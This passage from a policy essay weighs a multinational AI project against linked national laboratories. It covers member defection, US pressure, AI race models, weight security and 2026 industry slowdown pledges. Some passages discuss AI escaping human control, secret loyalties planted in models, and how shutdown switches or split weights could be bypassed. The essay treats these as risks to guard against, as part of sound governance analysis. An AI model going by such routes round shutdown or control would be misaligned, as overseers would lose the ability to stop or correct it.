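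National AI laboratories would face the same risk, because a memorandum between two institutes does not stop either country's legislature or security agencies from banning the exchange. The American order of June 2026 similarly overrode Anthropic's arrangements with its foreign customers.

### Members who left and came back

Treaties did not prevent countries from leaving CERN. Spain joined in 1961, left in 1969, largely because of the cost, and returned in 1983. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that his country would leave too, to save about €20 million a year. Physicists protested, and the chancellor overruled him in less than two weeks. The treaty had given Austrian physicists many years of work at CERN and a strong reason to defend membership.

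American scientists had helped to design the ITER reactor since the 1980s, but Congress stopped paying, and the United States dropped out at the end of the 1990s after the design agreement expired. The European Union, Japan and Russia carried on with a reactor that they expected to cost about half as much. The United States rejoined the negotiations in 2003 and signed the present treaty in 2006.

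The ITER treaty restricts withdrawal. No member could give notice in the first ten years, the European Union cannot leave because it is the host, and any country that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. But a member can stay in and withhold money. For 2008, the US Congress approved about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for the American part of ITER.

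In both cases the organisation survived the departure, so the country that left could return. CERN still had its accelerators and staff when Spain came back. But Spain and the United States left to save money, not to keep a valuable discovery to themselves, so neither exit shows what happens when a member leaves to gain an advantage over the others.

If linked national laboratories stop cooperating, each still has its machines, staff and latest model. A member of a single multinational project may have closed its own laboratory to join, which would give it more reason to stay and more to lose if the project collapses.

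### A network that changed its purpose

The main informal agreement among governments on advanced AI is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the public bodies that test the technology. Representatives from its ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) met in San Francisco in November 2024 to launch it. Its mission statement (2024) covered research on risks, common methods of testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and help for countries at every level of development. The statement committed the members to very little, since they only "plan to" do each of these things and share results "as appropriate".

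Vague wording lets each government decide for itself what it has agreed to. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* made this point about the Seoul agreement, from which the network grew. The members had said they wanted safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but each could interpret what that meant and how its institute should work.

In December 2025 the members changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported that the new name reflected a change in priorities. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government announced that Britain would coordinate the network, and justified the work mainly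 as a way to build the trust that people and businesses need to adopt AI. The founding statement had put much more weight on understanding risks and reducing harm.

The network has produced some useful work. Several members jointly tested an open model from Meta around the time of the launch, and later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the guidance explains how outside evaluators can choose benchmarks, make their results comparable and find out what a model can do at its best. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about what evaluators should publish, and France's about what to test first when money is short. The members plan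 to agree next on methods for testing agents.

All ten members were still listed in 2026, although the American government had changed and was much less interested in safety. The agreement probably survived because its members could redefine it. A treaty with the original aims might have led the United States to leave, or left the other members arguing over whether the United States was complying. This flexibility is fine for an exchange of testing methods, but it would be a serious weakness in an agreement to share a frontier model, where a partner might redefine its obligations after others had spent billions.

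The network is also an easy test of informal cooperation. Members publish much of what they write and don't have to share model weights or training secrets, so a country gains little by cheating.

### Buying off one member

A coalition that tried to build a frontier model would be much harder to hold together, because the United States could bargain with its members one at a time. Britain, the ally most likely to satisfy Washington on security, would be the most plausible recipient of the kind of offer Leicht fears. He doubts that Britain would refuse it, or even that it would join the coalition.

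Washington could use threats too. Brookings lists licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and trade measures on semiconductors. It also describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed. According to the draft, members cannot belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States. The immediate target seems to be a Chinese organisation, but the wording could cover a joint laboratory of American allies. Reuters, which reported the letter in August 2026, could not establish whether anyone would send it.

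Fast AI progress would make an exemption more valuable. In Winter-Levy et al.'s Chokepoint World scenario, where few foreigners get the best models, a government would gain most from a private deal when its partners most needed its cooperation.

One departure can make the next one cheaper to arrange. Suppose five governments own equal shares of a project that has a 50% chance of success and would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded. Each share is worth $100 billion. Washington offers one member chips and access worth $120 billion, and that member leaves. If the chance of success then drops to 30% and the other four divide the forfeited share equally, each of their shares is worth $75 billion. An offer of $80 billion would be enough to win over the next member.

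#### What the remedies would do

Money committed in advance mainly protects the members who remain. If each of the five governments paid its $100 billion share of Leicht's $500 billion programme at the start, the project could keep building after one of them left. If they paid in equal instalments over four years and one left after the first instalment, the project would lose $75 billion, or 15% of its budget. Prepayment does less to stop a member from leaving, because the member has already spent the money whether it stays or goes. Leicht also wants members to commit staff and infrastructure, but the project would have trouble keeping a data centre in a country that had left.

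A member that would forfeit its equity by leaving has its own reason to stay. If forfeiture lowers T, the gain from leaving in the model, from 9 to 6, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.60. But if the chance of success in the example fell to 10%, a stake would be worth only $20 billion, and Washington could easily offer more.

Giving every member a copy of the weights has the opposite effect, because a copy that protects a member against a cut-off also gives it a better fallback if it leaves. If that raises P from 1 to 2 while T is 9, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.86. The effect would fade as the copy aged. A coalition could therefore give all members a copy of each finished model and reserve the next version for those still paying.

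Leicht also proposes a "coercion shield" against Washington. If the United States blocked chip sales to the project, members would withhold the chipmaking machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips that American companies need. He hopes Nvidia, which would suffer directly, would lobby against a blockade. Brookings advises against using these supplies as a weapon, because doing so could provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. It prefers stockpiles, several suppliers and software that can move between machines. The shield also depends on a few countries. The Netherlands controls the most important machines, so Washington would have good reason to offer it a deal first.

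Linked laboratories need less protection against a member leaving, since none relies on the others for its budget or machines. Members also give up less by leaving, so a smaller offer would be enough to draw one away.

### How to find out

Existing data show how long agreements last, but not whether partners kept sharing once they had more to gain by stopping. Researchers could list joint technology programmes since 1945 and record whether each had a treaty and when its work gained large commercial or military value. They would then count the designs, data and staff that partners exchanged in the five years before and after. They would need to compare programmes with similar stakes, because governments often choose informal agreements for the most sensitive subjects. If treaty partners kept exchanging much more than informal partners did, the case for a single project would be stronger.

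The members of the testing network could keep a confidential log of every request for unpublished results, with the date and the reply, and publish yearly totals. If members granted a smaller share of requests as AI models became more dangerous, that would show the agreement was weakening, even if nobody had left.

The most direct test of the agreements would be if Washington again restricted foreign access to American models but exempted one or two allies. In June 2026 it cut off every foreign country at once, so no ally had to choose between its own access and its partners' needs. A coalition could prepare by asking each government to state in writing, in advance, what it would do if it alone were exempted.

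## Safety, theft and concentrated power

Partners who keep their agreement for decades may still build a dangerous model, have it stolen or use it to dominate other people. Supporters of a single project say that separate laboratories will race one another and cut corners on safety. Supporters of several laboratories answer that a single project concentrates too much power. Most of these people have frontier developers in mind, so their claims need adjusting for middle powers that are behind the frontier.

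### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of the race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

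A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

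se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

In this model, n is the number of teams, e is their hostility to one another, and μ is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their hostility and falls as skill matters more.

The model has two other versions, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which everyone knows everything. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

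| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Four teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = ½ | Four teams, e = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 67% | 80% | 56% | 68% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 80% | 42% | 61% |

In every column of the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking more risk. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader considers only its lead over the second team, Δ, and sets its safety at Δ/e or 1, whichever is lower, so it takes few precautions when a rival is close behind.

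For four hostile teams in the table, going from ignorance to full knowledge raises the risk from 75% to 80%. This seems to count against linked laboratories, which exist partly to exchange information. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology, along with merging, as a way to reduce hostility. If the exchange also halves the teams' hostility, the risk falls to 61%.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat three rivals than one. With e = ½ and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for four.

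### What the result depends on

A monopoly is safe in this model largely by assumption, because a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on precautions and full precautions remove all danger. A real monopoly could be careless or overconfident, or could give in to an impatient minister. It might also not know how to make its AI safe, however slowly it worked.

The model also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, and that teams choose once, without watching one another or making agreements. The later model in *To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single sprint with a series of rounds. Careful developers give up some of their payoff and advance more slowly, while only careless ones bear the risk. The number of rounds represents how distant the goal is. A distant goal should help cooperation, because partners have more rounds in which to punish a cheat.

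An experiment with human players suggests that fear, as well as calculation, affects decisions about safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate money, but it built up a private risk, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices, which also reflected their early moves, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. Two people playing a game differ greatly from two laboratories with boards, regulators and safety staff, but the result suggests that penalties alone may not stop a laboratory that thinks it is losing.

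Philosophers have also questioned whether racing is in a developer's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing adds to the risk of catastrophe, that its rewards may be smaller than people think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, a developer that expects its rival to go slowly should go slowly too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma that people who favour racing usually describe, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Developers would then need reassurance that their rivals will go slowly. Inspections and shared tests can help with that, but they help much less against a rival who would race even against a slow opponent.

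Separate laboratories carry another risk even if nobody is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone. Suppose each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. With four independent laboratories, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 19%. With a single project, the chance would be 5%, but fewer outsiders would be able to notice the mistake.

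### One western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare the two arrangements on racing, power and security in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024). Theirs is the most careful comparison, though they call it a rough research note.

They expect a single project to reduce the pressure on western developers to race one another, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation might restrain racing between separate companies. Competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which companies publish safety research and scrutinise one another's systems to look more responsible than their rivals.

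The effect on America's lead over China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might extend the lead, which would leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise too, and bureaucracy might slow the project enough to cancel the gain. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China could also find it politically hard to pause.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power, because several features of a monopoly would make a coup easier. A monopoly has no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and little commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would probably work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies would. Insiders could also more easily give its AI a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

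Their strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident either way. Their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because they had seen no plan that would stop a single project from ignoring the checks on it once it was powerful enough. They also think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than which one is chosen.

Whether centralising is safer depends on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from that cause below 10%. Suppose centralising cut that risk by a tenth but added two percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk of catastrophe started at 10%, centralising would lower it by one point, less than the two points it added to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who put the starting risk at 50% would expect a five-point reduction and should favour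 the single project.

They also assume that governments can regulate several companies well, and they admit this could be wrong. By late 2026 the main American instrument was the White House accord on AI safety, which the blogger Mowshowitz described in *AI #188* as "morally binding" (his quotation marks).

Counting American companies as separate centres of power poses a further problem for people outside the United States. These companies can check one another, but they are a poor check on a government that can give orders to all of them, as the order to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests.

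#### An international monopoly

MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, thinks an international monopoly could both slow development and restrain a would-be dictator, because several founders would hold shutdown switches and parts of the encrypted weights. This answers Hadshar and Davidson better than voting rights would, because a switch in Tokyo would still work if somebody in Washington ignored the treaty. But it would work only while the host government left the equipment alone, and half the data centres would be on American soil. Soldiers who controlled a building might bypass the switch, or keep the machines running on weights already in the chips' memory. Before building anything dangerous, the founders could test the safeguards by installing them in a small data centre and having the host country's best engineers try to defeat them.

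Hadshar and Davidson suggest less drastic safeguards. A central project could do only pre-training and safety tests, then share slightly older models with private companies that would adapt them and sell access. Alternatively, the leader could be required to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier training, that would limit the lead to about 17 months, or less if algorithms kept improving.

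### If the coalition is behind

A middle-power project would add a developer outside American and Chinese control, so it would spread power around the world even though it concentrated power among its members. If one host government could seize the machines, the coalition would still risk a coup from within, but the risk would be small while better models were available elsewhere.

In the racing model, if everyone knows everything and e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead of the next team takes a 20% risk of disaster. If a coalition closes the gap to 0.3, the leader's risk rises to 70%. A successful catch-up project could therefore make the whole race more dangerous, while four national laboratories that stay far behind would hardly affect the risk. The increase would be smaller if the leader trusted the newcomer more. At e = ½, a leader with a gap of 0.3 would take a 40% risk.

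The safety argument for merging national laboratories applies mainly to laboratories that could each reach the frontier on their own, and few could, according to the cost estimates. A coalition that wants to catch up in order to be independent should not also claim the safety benefits of a monopoly.

### Guarding the weights

Merging the laboratories would also affect the risk of theft. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, and more money to spend on each. But Hadshar and Davidson expect it to attract more serious attacks, and earlier ones. Some weaknesses also grow with size, because a larger project has more staff and buildings. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, but don't know whether that would offset attackers' stronger motive.

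If four laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 34%. A single project with a 5% risk would be much safer, even if its fame doubled that risk to 10%. But a theft from a national laboratory may do less damage, because its model may be less capable than the single project's. Weight theft is not a concern for laboratories that publish their weights, as the Swiss do with Apertus.

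Frontier companies have not set a high standard for security. After a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the company's security did not seem good enough to protect dangerous capabilities. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that later that year Anthropic delayed its next model, partly to improve security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Few national laboratories could assign as many people to such a search.

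A multinational project loses much of its advantage if every member keeps a copy of the model. With five copies, each with a 5% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 23%. To bring the overall risk back to 5%, each country would have to cut its own to about 1%, and the overall risk would depend largely on the least careful member. Low-communication training has the same weakness, since each site normally holds a complete copy while it trains.

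Splitting the encrypted weights works far better in theory. If nine founders each hold one part, any six parts unlock the model, and each part has a 10% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets six is about 1 in 16,000. But the model has to be unlocked to run, so a thief would do better to attack the data centre or its staff. Splitting the weights also would not protect a member from being cut off, because it would need its partners' consent to use the model. Giving members copies of only older models limits what a thief can take and what a member can lose. It would also discourage members from leaving.

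Multinational staff create a different problem, because each country has to rely on the others' vetting. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He had access to German centrifuge designs, so the German designers depended on the Dutch firm's security. Khan took what he learned back to Pakistan, which used it in its nuclear weapons programme.

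The wartime atomic bomb project makes nationality look less important. Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British team, passed secrets to the Soviet Union, but so did Theodore Hall, an American. Excluding foreigners would have stopped only one of them, and the project would have lost many good scientists. A multinational AI project would probably do better to let very few people of any nationality handle the model weights, and to have two people from different countries approve each copy. Training methods would be harder to protect, since researchers have to know them to do their jobs.

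### Whether rivals can slow down together

If competing laboratories could agree to slow down, the safety case for merging them would be much weaker. In 2026 the leading AI companies came closer to such an agreement than ever.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down, but did not call for a slowdown yet. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories disagreed about the remedy, and one from Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its own for two weeks (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*).

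On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow frontier AI development whenever safeguards could not keep up. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-level access, common safety standards and international coordination. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment for his company in that statement.

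| Company | September | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Committed to embedded evaluators and called for a slower pace | Working with outside evaluators; next pre-training run delayed by at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models paused |
| OpenAI | Promised evaluators the same access | Four outside groups with limited access; a proposal for common limits; new frontier models released |
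| Google DeepMind | Its chairman, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the essay | A new frontier model, Gemini Neon, released |

OpenAI's agreements with four evaluation groups show that a company can deliver less than it promised. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety group, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they did not meet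 Altman's pledge. Still, OpenAI copied at least part of Anthropic's promise without any law requiring it, which is some evidence for a race to the top.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to measure a joint slowdown. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. By OpenAI's measurements, log-perplexity was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model, and further transformative abilities might appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that neither the post nor early coverage mentioned another company agreeing. Companies also test on different text, and a model can become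 more capable by reasoning for longer without its perplexity changing.

Anthropic went furthest in practice. On 30 November it announced that pre-training of its next model would start in January at the earliest, instead of November, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed a legal framework, with a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If each generation took 90 days, a 14-day wait would slow the cycle by at most 13%, and a 90-day wait by at most half, because engineers can keep working with the older model in the meantime.

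No joint slowdown had happened by early December. Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #196* that OpenAI and Google had both released new frontier models in November. Anthropic's delay shows that one company can hold back for some weeks, even in the month it sold shares to the public, but it does not show that rivals will wait. Critics also doubt that the industry should set its own pace. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported that other critics called the companies' understanding a cartel. An agreement strong enough to stop a race would give its members some of the power of a monopoly.

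Almost all the pledges came from American companies, whose government could turn a promise into law and permit talks that might otherwise break competition rules. National laboratories in Japan, France and Canada would have no common government with those powers. However, they would face less pressure from shareholders, and their governments could make funding depend on stopping at an agreed limit. Before any of the laboratories has a model worth releasing, they should name the test, the limit and the person who can halt training if they want to be able to stop together.
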